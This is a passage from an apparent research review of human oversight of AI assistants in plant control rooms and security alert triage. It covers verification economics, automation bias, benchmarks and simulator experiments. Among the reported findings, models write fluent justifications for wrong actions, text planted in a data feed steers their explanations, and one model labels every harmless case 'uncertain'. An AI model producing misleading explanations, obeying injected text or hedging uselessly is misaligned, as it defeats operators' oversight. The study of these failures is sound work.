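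Time pressure raises c because other alarms wait while the operator checks a suggestion. If those alarms make each minute count three times as much, the five-minute check in the example counts as 15 minutes and isn't worth making, even from the company's point of view. An operator who skips it has made a reasonable choice in a badly staffed control room. Operators may also face a fixed deadline. Huang and colleagues add a limit on time and attention to their model and find that this limit can rule out both manual work and thorough checking, so some workers use the AI because nothing else fits into the time available.

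Operators also have to estimate p, and accepting suggestions unchecked gives them poor information about it. If a network fault clears by itself just after an engineer enlarges a database, the engineer may conclude that the assistant was right about the database. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who learn the true quality of an answer only if they verify it, while unchecked use gives them a weaker and overly favourable signal. Huang and colleagues show that even a modest overestimate, such as believing that a 65 per cent accurate AI is 70 per cent accurate, leads more workers to hand over work that they would have done better themselves.

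Colleagues can make this worse. Biswas also lets the simulated users see how often their peers accept answers unchecked, which makes doing so more attractive. In a simplified version of the model, the share of users u who don't check satisfies:

u = 1 / (1 + exp[−θ × (s × u − k)])

Here, s is the strength of the peer influence, k is the advantage of being careful, and θ measures how consistently people choose the option that looks better. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and k = 0.3, the equation has two stable solutions, at about 7 and 93 per cent. Two control rooms with the same assistant and equally capable staff could therefore settle into opposite habits, depending on how they started.

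The full simulation, with 400 users who differ from one another, changed more smoothly and did not lock into either state. Peer influence still raised the average loss due to unchecked answers from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a scale where 1 means always accepting completely wrong answers. Making people's checks visible to their colleagues reversed the effect. Biswas uses the model to isolate mechanisms, not to forecast how any real workplace would behave, so the direction of these effects deserves more confidence than their size.

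A manager could also reward checking directly, which leads more workers to verify in the model by Huang and colleagues. Such a reward might mostly produce more clicks, though, because software can record whether an operator opened a panel but not whether the operator thought about its contents.

### Two checkers with the same evidence

Companies often describe the operator as a second line of defence, but how much protection a second checker adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

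P(both wrong) = P(assistant wrong) × P(operator wrong, given that the assistant is wrong)

Suppose an assistant names the wrong cause in 60 of 1,000 investigations. An operator who works from the raw data catches 80 per cent of these errors, so 12 remain. Now suppose the operator sees only the evidence the assistant selected. In 40 of the 60 cases, everything on the screen fits the wrong cause, and the operator catches only 4 errors. In the other 20, at least one contrary reading is visible, and the operator still catches 16. That leaves 40 errors, more than three times as many, although the operator is just as skilled and careful.

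The operator now catches one in three wrong suggestions, so d has fallen from 0.8 to 0.33. The five-minute check in the outage example now saves only 2.4 minutes, so it is no longer worthwhile. A screen that hides contrary evidence makes errors harder to catch and gives the operator a good reason to stop looking for them. Telling operators to be more vigilant would accomplish little until the screen changed.

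Repeating a check has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues extend their model to several rounds of verification and assume that each round has an independent chance of finding the error. Three checks that each catch half of all errors would then catch 87.5 per cent between them. If the operator reads the same evidence panel three times, the total may stay close to 50 per cent.

Independent evidence is very powerful by comparison. Suppose a flag has a 4.5 per cent chance of being real, and a second instrument, as accurate as the assistant, also indicates a fault. The chance rises to 82 per cent if the instrument's errors are independent of the assistant's, but stays at 4.5 per cent if both indications come from the same stuck flow meter.

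Missed faults show the effect most clearly. Over 100 days, the assistant with the middle threshold flags 475 of 500 faults. An operator who looks only at flags will miss the other 25, however good their judgement is. An operator who also scans the unflagged readings and notices 80 per cent of the faults among them misses 5. A less favourable case is probably more realistic. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 cases a broken sensor shows a normal value, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. The scan then finds 12 of the other 15 faults, and the operator misses 13, including the 10 that can only be found with information from outside the screen.

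Checking unflagged readings one at a time would be impractical, since only about one in 40,000 comes from a fault. An overview display lets an operator scan thousands at once. If a daily scan takes 15 minutes and finds 12 faults in 100 days, each fault found takes 125 minutes of scanning, so the scan is worthwhile if catching a fault saves more time than that.

All these figures assume that the operator recognises every real fault among the flags. An operator who wrongly dismisses one in ten correct flags misses about 48 more faults, more than the scan could catch, so scanning cannot replace reducing false flags.

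### Complying with flags and relying on silence

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when the system raises a flag, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing when it does not. Schuler traces the distinction to work by Meyer in 2001 and 2004. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

In the example with 10,000 readings, the assistant's flags are right 4.5 per cent of the time and its silence is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Operators who learn from experience will come to doubt flags and trust silence. But because faults are rare, silence would be right 99.95 per cent of the time even if the assistant were broken and never flagged anything. Axelsson makes the same point about intrusion detection, where silence looks almost perfectly reliable whatever share of attacks the software detects. A long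 quiet period is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant works. A better test is to introduce known faults, or replay recorded ones, and count how many the assistant flags.

Schuler reports that experiments have given conflicting results on whether compliance (responding to flags) and reliance (trusting silence) are independent. In some, false alarms also made people less willing to trust silence. That is plausible, because an operator who has seen many false flags may conclude that the whole system is poor. If the two were fully independent, designers could treat them separately, reducing false alarms to improve compliance and reducing misses to improve reliance.

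The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from research on alarms that are either on or off, and it applies less neatly to an assistant's suggested causes. An operator who accepts "faulty control valve" complies with that suggestion and also relies on the absence of other suggestions. The same is true when the assistant lists three hypotheses and the operator assumes that one of them must be right.

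### Attention, and what it does not explain

Operators often stop looking at a display without noticing, although the rule for checking treats each check as a decision. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey focus on this problem in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They describe complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard requires, with worse performance as a result. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They argue that it overlaps with automation bias and that attention is central to both.

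On this account, operators gradually learn to stop checking a reliable assistant. Skipping a check usually has no consequence, because the assistant was right, so the habit grows stronger. When the assistant eventually fails, the operator may make an omission or commission error and then become more careful for a time. The reviewers found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

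Attention can also fail when an operator is looking in the right place. The operator may look at a steady pressure reading and not notice that it contradicts the suggested cause. The checking rule cannot explain this failure, because the operator has already made the effort to check.

The account depends on a standard for how much monitoring is enough, which is hard to set. This difficulty matters more because Huang and colleagues show that people can check less than their employer would like without any lapse of attention. A missed fault does not by itself show that the operator was complacent, since even the best plan for dividing attention will miss something. Investigators would need to know what else the operator had to do at the time and how much time and effort a check would have taken.

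In a 2015 experiment in simulated process control, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than the sudden absence of advice did. This suggests that automation bias involves more than reduced monitoring. A wrong suggestion can also bias how an operator interprets later readings.

The account also focuses on one person at a display, so it leaves out the influence of colleagues that Biswas models. It also does not cover an operator who pays full attention to a screen that lacks the decisive reading. Records of which readings operators opened can help distinguish these explanations. If the contrary reading was available and nobody opened it, the reason may be inattention, time pressure or weak incentives. If the operator opened it and still accepted the wrong cause, the problem lies in how the operator interpreted it. If the reading was unavailable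 on the screen, the designers should look first at how the assistant selects evidence.

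## Benchmark tests: how well assistants interpret readings and investigate alerts

How carefully an operator should check an assistant depends on how often it makes mistakes and what kind it makes, since some are much easier to notice than others. Benchmarks provide evidence on both. They are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, so researchers can run different models on the same tasks and count the errors. Researchers published many benchmarks in 2026, but several used models from 2024 or 2025, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

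### Matching symptoms to causes

The simplest of these tasks is to identify which failures could cause an abnormal reading, such as an unusual temperature, or which sensor would show a suspected failure. It needs no sensor data. FailureSensorIQ, a benchmark from IBM Research, has 2,667 multiple-choice questions of these two kinds about ten types of equipment, such as pumps, turbines and transformers. One question asks which of five measurements is most relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor, and the correct answer is current.

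In July 2026, Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, compared two ways of answering. They set aside 534 questions for testing and used the other 2,133 as training data. Their first method is a search that uses no generative language model. It turns each option into a separate query, such as whether current is relevant to a rotor winding fault, and compares it with entries made from the training questions. Some entries record a correct option and others an incorrect one:

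score = (mean similarity to the two closest correct entries) − 0.75 × (mean similarity to the two closest incorrect entries)

The first method chooses the option with the highest score. The second puts the question to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, using the model either without extra training or after training it further on the 2,133 questions.

Without extra training, Qwen answered 55 per cent correctly, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt did not help. A search that combined word matching with similarity of meaning reached 73 per cent, and the trained model reached 88 per cent. Every method was better at picking out the option that doesn't fit than the one that does. The combined search, for instance, scored 80 per cent on the first task and 59 per cent on the second. The second task is closer to what an operator with an abnormal reading needs.

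Damarla and Zhu then reworded the questions, reordered the options and added more wrong ones. The trained model fell to between 41 and 43 per cent, and the combined search to between 27 and 29 per cent. Extra options explain part of this drop because they make a lucky guess less likely. The search method scores each option separately, so reordering can't explain its losses, and other changes such as the new wording must be responsible. Both methods probably relied on test questions that closely resembled the training questions. Operators won't describe symptoms in a benchmark's wording, so the lower figures are the safer guide for this model. The study did not test larger models, so these figures are of little use in predicting how they would perform.

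### Reading the sensors

In an early trial, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected GPT-4o to a test facility in which electric heaters stand in for a reactor core. When they fed it impossible data, such as negative flow rates and inverted temperatures, the model flagged the problem. They don't report how many such readings they tried or how many the model missed. A simple rule rejecting negative flow rates would also catch some of them without AI.

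Their one worked example is less encouraging than they suggest. The facility was idle, and the user asked what would happen if power demand rose. GPT-4o compared the idle readings with a simulated forecast for higher power and concluded that the heaters were "not operating at the required power level". Nobody had raised the power yet, so the model described a normal idle state as a shortfall.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a later test, measures models' errors on recordings from robot arms that move parts, drive screws and fit pegs into holes, some with deliberately caused faults. Six models answered 3,000 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at describing what a machine was doing, but scored only 11.8 per cent on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On a small sample of these questions, scored without the correction for guessing, a robotics expert reached 96 per cent and the best model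 71 per cent, so the data contained answers that the models missed.

GPT-5.1 scored highest on diagnosis and repair, at 21.5 per cent. It scored between 50 and 67 per cent on collisions and misaligned pegs, which produce a sudden jolt in the signal, but zero on missing screws and unstable mountings. It also recognised only 14 per cent of normal recordings as normal. That figure must rest on few recordings, because the researchers spread 143 questions evenly over many causes, but false alarms matter in a plant, where nearly all readings are normal. When the task was to find one wrong setting, GPT-5.1 typically listed 8 to 12 general adjustments, and it gave a fully correct answer once in 143 attempts. Even if such a list contains the right adjustment, the operator still has to work out which one it is.

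In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven newer models in October: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Many plants already have a conventional fault detector, so a language model may only need to combine the detector's answer with other information. Kim used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Each run was normal or had one of five faults. The models diagnosed each run from a summary of 52 variables, first alone and then with a small statistical detector's answer.

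On average, the models were right 64.7 per cent of the time on their own and 77.4 per cent with the detector's help. The detector alone was right 83.3 per cent of the time, so an operator who saw only its output would have received more accurate diagnoses. At least one of the two was right in 92.8 per cent of cases, so combining them could have improved accuracy considerably.

The most common mistake was to ignore the detector when it was right. When the detector was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. When the model's first answer was right and the detector was wrong, the model gave up its correct answer in 15 of 99 cases. Models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but also abandoned 9 of its 12 correct answers when the detector disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the detector by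 itself and kept all 15 of its correct answers, but it accepted none of 15 corrections. A supplier that replaces one model with another could therefore change which mistakes an operator has to watch for, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither, they accepted fewer wrong answers but ignored more correct ones. When the prompt also repeated each model's own first diagnosis, the models ignored 215 of the 295 corrections. Letting four of the models reason for longer improved their own diagnoses by 5.2 points but the combined result by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Kim told the models in the prompts that the detector's answer was not physical evidence, which may have made them more likely to discount it.

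A separate test used vibration data from damaged bearings. Wrong advice overturned correct diagnoses about 25 percentage points less often on average when the prompt included the frequencies that each kind of damage should produce.

### Deciding what to look for

An assistant that runs an investigation has to choose which data to look at, a choice Kim made for the models. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) discusses results from AssetOpsBench, a set of 141 maintenance tasks based on cooling equipment in a data centre. GPT-4.1, the best of seven models, completed about 65 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent when its work was organised differently. The failures included equipment identifiers that don't exist, miscounted events and invented sensor readings. Many of these occur because the language model has to count and look things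 up, which a database does exactly. A newer model did better on similar work. In *PHMForge* (2026), which has 99 tasks on equipment health, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6 per cent.

The most detailed evidence on how investigations fail comes from computer security. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can start from a single alert, search the surrounding records, and either close the alert as harmless or escalate it to an analyst. The benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity through a live security monitoring system. Of its 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to an attack, and most of those come from attempts to find hidden directories and weak points on a website.

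All the agents used GPT-4.1, organised in five ways. In the simplest, the model made up to three searches and answered. The others let each result guide the next search, took a majority vote of three investigations, had the model revise its own answer, or had it write and answer checking questions first. The simplest approach missed the fewest attack alerts, 40.4 per cent. The approach with checking questions used more than six times as much text as the simplest and missed 70.2 per cent. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one approach, so the evidence was usually available.

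Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. An empty result shows only that one search found no records, but the agents tended to treat it as a sign that the alert was harmless. The agent that let each result guide the next search closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one found records. This habit can look sensible because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks.

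Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. The agent that revised its own answers corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones, usually without finding any new records. The checking questions corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132.

In four of the five approaches, the agents also made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closed alert may never reach a person.

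Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these habits. One agent plans the searches and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence. A conventional program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. A second agent sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A third agent makes the decision or orders more searches. It may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was reasonably complete.

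With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, while the other approaches sent 8.5 to 14 per cent. In a second recording with different attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

The debate between agents probably accounts for little of this gain. Tsegai and colleagues ran parts of the system separately on 300 alerts and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were right. The first agent alone scored 0.917 and the full system scored 0.952. That difference could be due to chance, and the full system used more than five times as much text. The simplest of the original approaches had scored 0.744 on the full set, so most of the improvement seems to come from the redesigned first agent, which is instructed to treat a search that finds nothing as inconclusive.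 The choice of model also matters. In the full system, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.656.

An assistant can also be too cautious to be useful. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four models, running each 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on harmless logs. GPT-5-mini called every attack run malicious but every harmless run "uncertain", so an analyst would still have had to examine them all. Claude 3 Haiku was right in 94 per cent of attack runs and 89 per cent of harmless ones. Each set of runs repeated the same half hour of logs, so these figures show how consistent the models were on two cases but give much less evidence of how they would handle others.

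False alarms also remain common on data from working security teams. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divided investigations among specialised agents and reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent, but the typical time per alert rose from 45 seconds to two and a half minutes. Four of the seven authors work for a security vendor.

An assistant can identify the right cause after a poor investigation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 investigations of faults in software built from many small connected services. Agents often named the right service without working out how the fault had spread from it. When they failed, they had often drifted away from the affected services or left decisive evidence unused. A tool built to correct these problems raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model and software. If the explanation has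 gaps, an operator will find even a correct cause hard to confirm and may reasonably reject it.

Assistants that question operators also have to deal with vague answers, which are common. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests this with fault-finding conversations in which a simulated user replies imprecisely and the model sometimes has to correct an earlier mistake. Models had trouble staying consistent and planning ahead.

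### Explanations that read well and are wrong

During a busy shift, an operator may read only the assistant's explanation. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran tested such explanations in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (September 2026). A control program estimated German electricity demand from recorded data and chose whether to raise or lower generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the program's estimates, the latest reading and the chosen action, and wrote a sentence explaining the action.

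The first type of failure was accepting corrupted readings. Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to ten consecutive demand readings, which shifted the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. The 30 explanations relied on the same bad readings as the program and none questioned them, so they gave no protection against the corruption. When true demand was 52,180 megawatts and the reading was 52,780, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as "a routine response". However, the added 600 megawatts was only about one and a half times the program's usual error, and the study did not test whether a simple statistical check would have caught it. A careful person with the same numbers might have missed it too.

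The second type was justifying wrong actions. Raval and colleagues selected 20 steps at which the program moved generation in the opposite direction to demand, although it had calculated that another option was better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each defended the action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models quoted the figures correctly but presented the mistake as, for example, caution about costs.

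This was partly due to the prompt, which asked why the program had chosen the action and so implied there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues consider such prompts realistic, but they did not try a neutral one asking whether the action fitted the readings. The cases also came from about eight days of data, and the researchers kept no clear record of how they chose them. The range of 80 to 95 per cent therefore applies to this prompt and sample, and other systems could differ considerably.

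The third type was that text planted in the data feed could steer what the models wrote.

Raval and colleagues say they did not run a study with human operators. They assume that a fluent but wrong account would mislead its reader. Earlier research on automation bias makes this plausible, but they describe it as a separate question that even a study with about ten people could begin to answer.

### From a test score to a control room

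The error rate in a benchmark depends on its mix of cases, which rarely matches that of a particular plant or network. In ALERT-BENCH, 18 per cent of alerts belonged to an attack. AIDA escalated 230 alerts, of which 218 belonged to an attack (a positive predictive value of 95 per cent) and 12 were among the 1,022 harmless alerts. If only one alert in 1,000 belonged to an attack, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 8 per cent.

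The faults in *FactoryBench* are sudden and occur one at a time, whereas faults in working factories often develop slowly and in combination. Even a test that replays a plant's own past faults leaves out faults the plant has never had.

Nor do these scores show whether an operator would catch the errors. Tsegai and colleagues leave the question of how analysts would use AIDA's records to future work, and Damarla and Zhu put tests with people outside the scope of theirs. The errors do differ in what an operator would need in order to notice them:

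| Error | Where it occurred | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing an identifier or a reading | AssetOpsBench | Looking it up in the original records |
| Seeing a fault in normal data | GPT-5.1 in *FactoryBench* | Familiarity with normal operation |
| Ignoring a correct detector | Claude Opus 5.5 and others in Kim's test | The detector's own answer, shown separately |
| Closing an alert after empty searches | GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH | A list of the searches, and a wider search |
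| Explaining corrupted readings as normal | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini in the test by Raval and colleagues | An independent measurement |

A wrongly closed alert is especially hard to catch because it leaves the operator's queue, so nothing prompts a second look. Re-examining a random sample of closed alerts would help, but less so as the assistant improves. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, of which 7 were part of an attack. An analyst who re-examined 50 of the closed alerts at random would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding any of those 7.

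## Simulator experiments: operators working with AI advice and faulty alerts

A benchmark score is little help in predicting what an operator will do with the assistant's answer, so researchers sit people at a simulated control desk, give some of them AI advice and compare how they do. One such experiment simulated the formaldehyde plant with the methanol tank. Its assistant was almost always right, so the results mainly concern the effect of good advice. Studies of how people handle bad advice have mostly used tasks involving security alerts, drones and threat images.

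### Good advice in the formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. The study had four groups. The basic group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The paper group also had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less critical alarms. The on-screen group had prioritised alarms and read its procedures on a display, and the AI group had the same setup plus the assistant. The fair test of the assistant is therefore to compare the AI group with the on-screen group, each of which had 21 people.

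Every participant dealt with three faults. The easiest was a failure of the tank's automatic pressure control, which meant the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. A failure of the nitrogen supply was harder. The hardest was a cooling fault near the reactor that set off an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time the researchers assumed the repair would be complete.

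In both tank faults, the AI group took manual control and cleared the low-pressure alarm sooner than the on-screen group. All these differences had p-values below 0.001 (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the support had no effect). The AI group also set off fewer alarms, and when the supply failed, the consequences for the tank were milder. Amazu and colleagues present the times as charts and significance tests but don't state the average time saved, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than its direction.

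Part of the speed probably came from the assistant reporting a fault before the first alarm sounds, while people in the on-screen group had to notice the falling flow themselves or wait for the alarm. The assistant also shows a shortened procedure that fits the situation, so operators don't have to search for the right one. An early anomaly flag with no suggested cause might have produced some of the same gain, but no group had one.

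Faster reactions didn't lead to fewer failures. Nearly everyone handled the easiest fault whatever support they had, and the AI and on-screen groups failed about equally often when the nitrogen supply broke down. Amazu and colleagues also built two statistical models to find out what predicts failure, and reaction time wasn't a useful predictor in either.

In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms than the on-screen group (p = 0.018), and no other difference was significant. If anything, the AI group held off the rise in reactor temperature for less time (p = 0.06). The two models give these chances of success:

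| Support | Failed nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| The same plus AI advice | 91% | 31% | 45% |

For the flood, the Bayesian network puts the paper group far ahead, while the regression puts the AI group slightly ahead of everyone. Amazu and colleagues use the Bayesian result to suggest that simple, familiar paper procedures may work better than more advanced tools in a crisis. That may be true, but they compared each group only with the next one up, so they never tested the paper group against the AI group. With just over 20 people in each, a gap of 21 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

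The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI in a flood. If 36 per cent of the on-screen group succeeded, the assistant would have had to raise that figure to about 75 per cent to give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. The clearest result in the flood was about alarm prioritisation, which needs no AI. The paper group failed significantly less often than the basic group (p = 0.034).

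*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely reason why good advice helped so little. The recommended cooling setting rose and fell in waves, so participants had to read a changing number and copy it into the controller while alarms kept arriving. Their settings strayed further from the recommendation than in the tank faults, and their workload rose. Higgins and colleagues would give this kind of fast, repetitive adjustment to a machine. Here, participants were mostly relaying the software's settings to the valve, and doing so slowly. Abbas and colleagues consider full automation and fully manual control as remedies for such situations.

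Amazu and colleagues also hoped to use the plant's logs to identify in real time which operators were about to fail, so that someone could help them. Their Bayesian network identified 78 per cent of failures and wrongly predicted failure in about 6 per cent of successful runs. But 28 per cent of the runs in the test data ended in failure. In a control room where one response in 100 fails, only about 12 per cent of the warnings would be correct at the same error rates. The best predictor was the number of alarms, which rises when an operator is already losing control, so a warning based on it might come too late.

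### Less work, and perhaps less awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared a group that had the assistant with a group that had only on-screen procedures. They give the total as 47 participants, although their groups of 25 and 23 add up to 48. The simulator, faults and forms of support match those of Amazu and colleagues, and both papers cite the same published data set. The two papers almost certainly describe many of the same people, so any findings they share come from two analyses of one experiment, not from a replication.

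Abbas and colleagues also measured workload, attention and awareness. The AI group worked faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on two measures of situation awareness, a questionnaire and a think-aloud assessment of how people monitored, planned and intervened.

Awareness rose according to the abstract and conclusion, but fell according to the results and discussion. The results deserve more weight because they describe the actual scores. The evidence for a fall is still modest, because the paper only charts rescaled scores and gives neither the size of the difference in awareness nor a significance test for it. The questionnaire also covers concentration, arousal and spare mental capacity, so someone who found the task easy and concentrated less could score lower even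 if they understood just as much.

A real fall in awareness would matter, because self-rated awareness was the strongest predictor of success when Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers to their regression. However, participants filled in the questionnaires between scenarios, and someone who has just let a reactor overheat is likely to rate their awareness low for that reason alone.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that during the first critical alarm, the AI group looked more at the assistant's suggestion than at the procedure. The suggestion is a shorter version of the steps in the procedure, so this does not necessarily show over-reliance. It would be more worrying if people had looked less at the plant. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group opened fewer process displays, the screens with readings from each part of the plant, but Amazu and colleagues tested this for each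 fault separately and found no significant difference.

There is good evidence that participants replaced one set of instructions with another, but little evidence that they stopped looking at readings. Three runs of 15 to 18 minutes may be too short for the gradual decline in checking that the attention account predicts.

### Advice that was never really wrong

The experiment cannot show whether participants would have caught bad advice, because they received almost none. Abbas and colleagues treated the assistant's recommendations as "ideally optimal", except for the ten seconds in which it named the wrong part, and counted any departure from them as human error. A participant who obeyed blindly would have scored very well on this measure, and better than one who paused to compare the recommendation with the pressure reading.

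This affects how to read several of their other findings. For example, people who followed the assistant more closely recovered the plant faster, which is bound to happen when the assistant is right. That result doesn't show how they would have fared with a stuck flow meter.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to working operators. On average, participants were 25 and rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5. Experienced operators may notice a falling flow before any software reports it, so an early flag would give them less of a head start. They would also probably know the recovery steps by heart and gain less from a shortened procedure. The difficulty of copying a moving number during a flood seems more likely to carry over, since experienced operators would also have to do it alongside other tasks.

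The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people more or less willing to follow the assistant. Abbas and colleagues closely examined six people in the AI group. The one with the most industry experience used the on-screen procedures, while the one with the least followed the AI and ignored the procedures. Across the whole sample, though, people who were more familiar with control rooms found the assistant more helpful and used it more. One person who ignored the assistant and failed still gave it a high trust score. The researchers suggest this may be because following it would have gone better.

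Simulator experiments can test experienced operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a U.S. government laboratory, that sought people with substantial expertise in running power grids. Participants worked in a realistic replica of a utility's control room, with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. Pandemic rules limited the study to one participant at a time, so it couldn't examine how operators on a shift would use the machine learning recommendations together.

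### Security alerts with misleading recommendations

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) deliberately made an AI assistant unreliable. Participants sorted a stream of simulated security alerts using the assistant, which recommended a priority and severity for each. Some alerts were clearly harmless or malicious, while others were borderline or came with misleading recommendations. The participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were security analysts. Each worked alone for one session and explained some decisions aloud.

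Two habits emerged, and each tended to last once it had formed. Some people accepted more and more recommendations as the session went on, spent less time on each, and came to describe their decisions as obvious. Others lost confidence after an early mistake and kept checking and overruling the tool, even when its later recommendations were correct. A few switched between the two habits depending on how serious or ambiguous an alert looked.

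People also accepted firmly worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when they justified a decision. A run of confident recommendations led people to start accepting advice automatically sooner. This is a reason for caution with language models, which can produce firmly worded recommendations that are only guesses.

These findings are plausible but hard to weigh, because Malamas and Koutras don't state how many people took part or how large any of the effects were. They also don't report separately how often people accepted the misleading recommendations, which matters because growing acceptance is a problem only if it extends to wrong advice. Shorter decision times would be expected with practice.

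The claim about early mistakes has a more serious problem. Malamas and Koutras write that people who met errors early became sceptical, but also that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for all of them. If so, everyone met the same early errors. The sceptics may have been the people who noticed them, and someone careful enough to notice an error is likely to keep checking anyway. To separate the effect of the tool's behaviour from differences between people, the experiment would need to show one group an error early and another group the same error later.

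If early errors do have this effect, two teams using the same tool could end up with opposite habits, as in Biswas's simplified model, just because one of them received a bad recommendation on the first day.

### Drones and the two kinds of error

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compared people's responses to misses and false alarms. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with an aid that warned of collisions. One version was prone to false alarms and another to misses. According to a co-author's slides, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), there was also a perfect aid, and the faulty ones were right 70 per cent of the time.

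In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had earlier linked false alarms to compliance (acting on a warning) and misses to reliance (doing nothing when there is no warning). But a false alarm interrupts people, while a miss can go unnoticed, so people may have been responding only to how noticeable an error was, not to its kind. To separate the two, Jackson and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable.

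People still complied less with the aid that was prone to false alarms and relied less on the aid that was prone to misses. Trust in both aids fell to a similar degree, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown which behaviour had changed. Yamani reports that trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. Loss of trust explained part of the effect of errors on compliance but did not explain the effect on reliance.

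Plant managers would learn more about oversight by recording how often operators investigate flags and how often they check unflagged readings than by asking operators whether they trust the assistant, which is a poor test of oversight.

Several works, including *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite a reliability threshold of about 70 to 75 per cent, below which an aid can leave people worse off than having none. Yamani calls error rates of around 30 per cent in earlier experiments, equivalent to about 70 per cent reliability, unrealistically high.

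A high error rate gives researchers more wrong recommendations to analyse in a simulator experiment. If 68 people each judge 20 recommendations, an error rate of 30 per cent produces 408 wrong ones, and a rate of 1 per cent produces about 14. But someone who sees an error every few minutes has good reason to watch for the next one, so experiments with high error rates probably underestimate how often operators accept an error from an assistant that has been right for weeks.

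### Checking an alarm against the evidence

In many alarm experiments, participants can only believe the alarm or ignore it. Operators can usually also check the readings behind it. Researchers call such evidence "alarm validity information" and call looking at it before deciding "cross-checking". At the University of Michigan, Schuler studied cross-checking by combining the results of earlier experiments and then running new ones.

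The combined results show that people adjust their checking to the quality of the aid. As positive predictive value rose, people accepted more alarms without a check (regression coefficient 0.74). If that is an ordinary slope, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of correct alarms corresponds to about 7 points more unchecked acceptance. The coefficient for accepting silence without a check was 0.89. Cross-checking fell as the aid improved, with coefficients of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silence. The difference between these two was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

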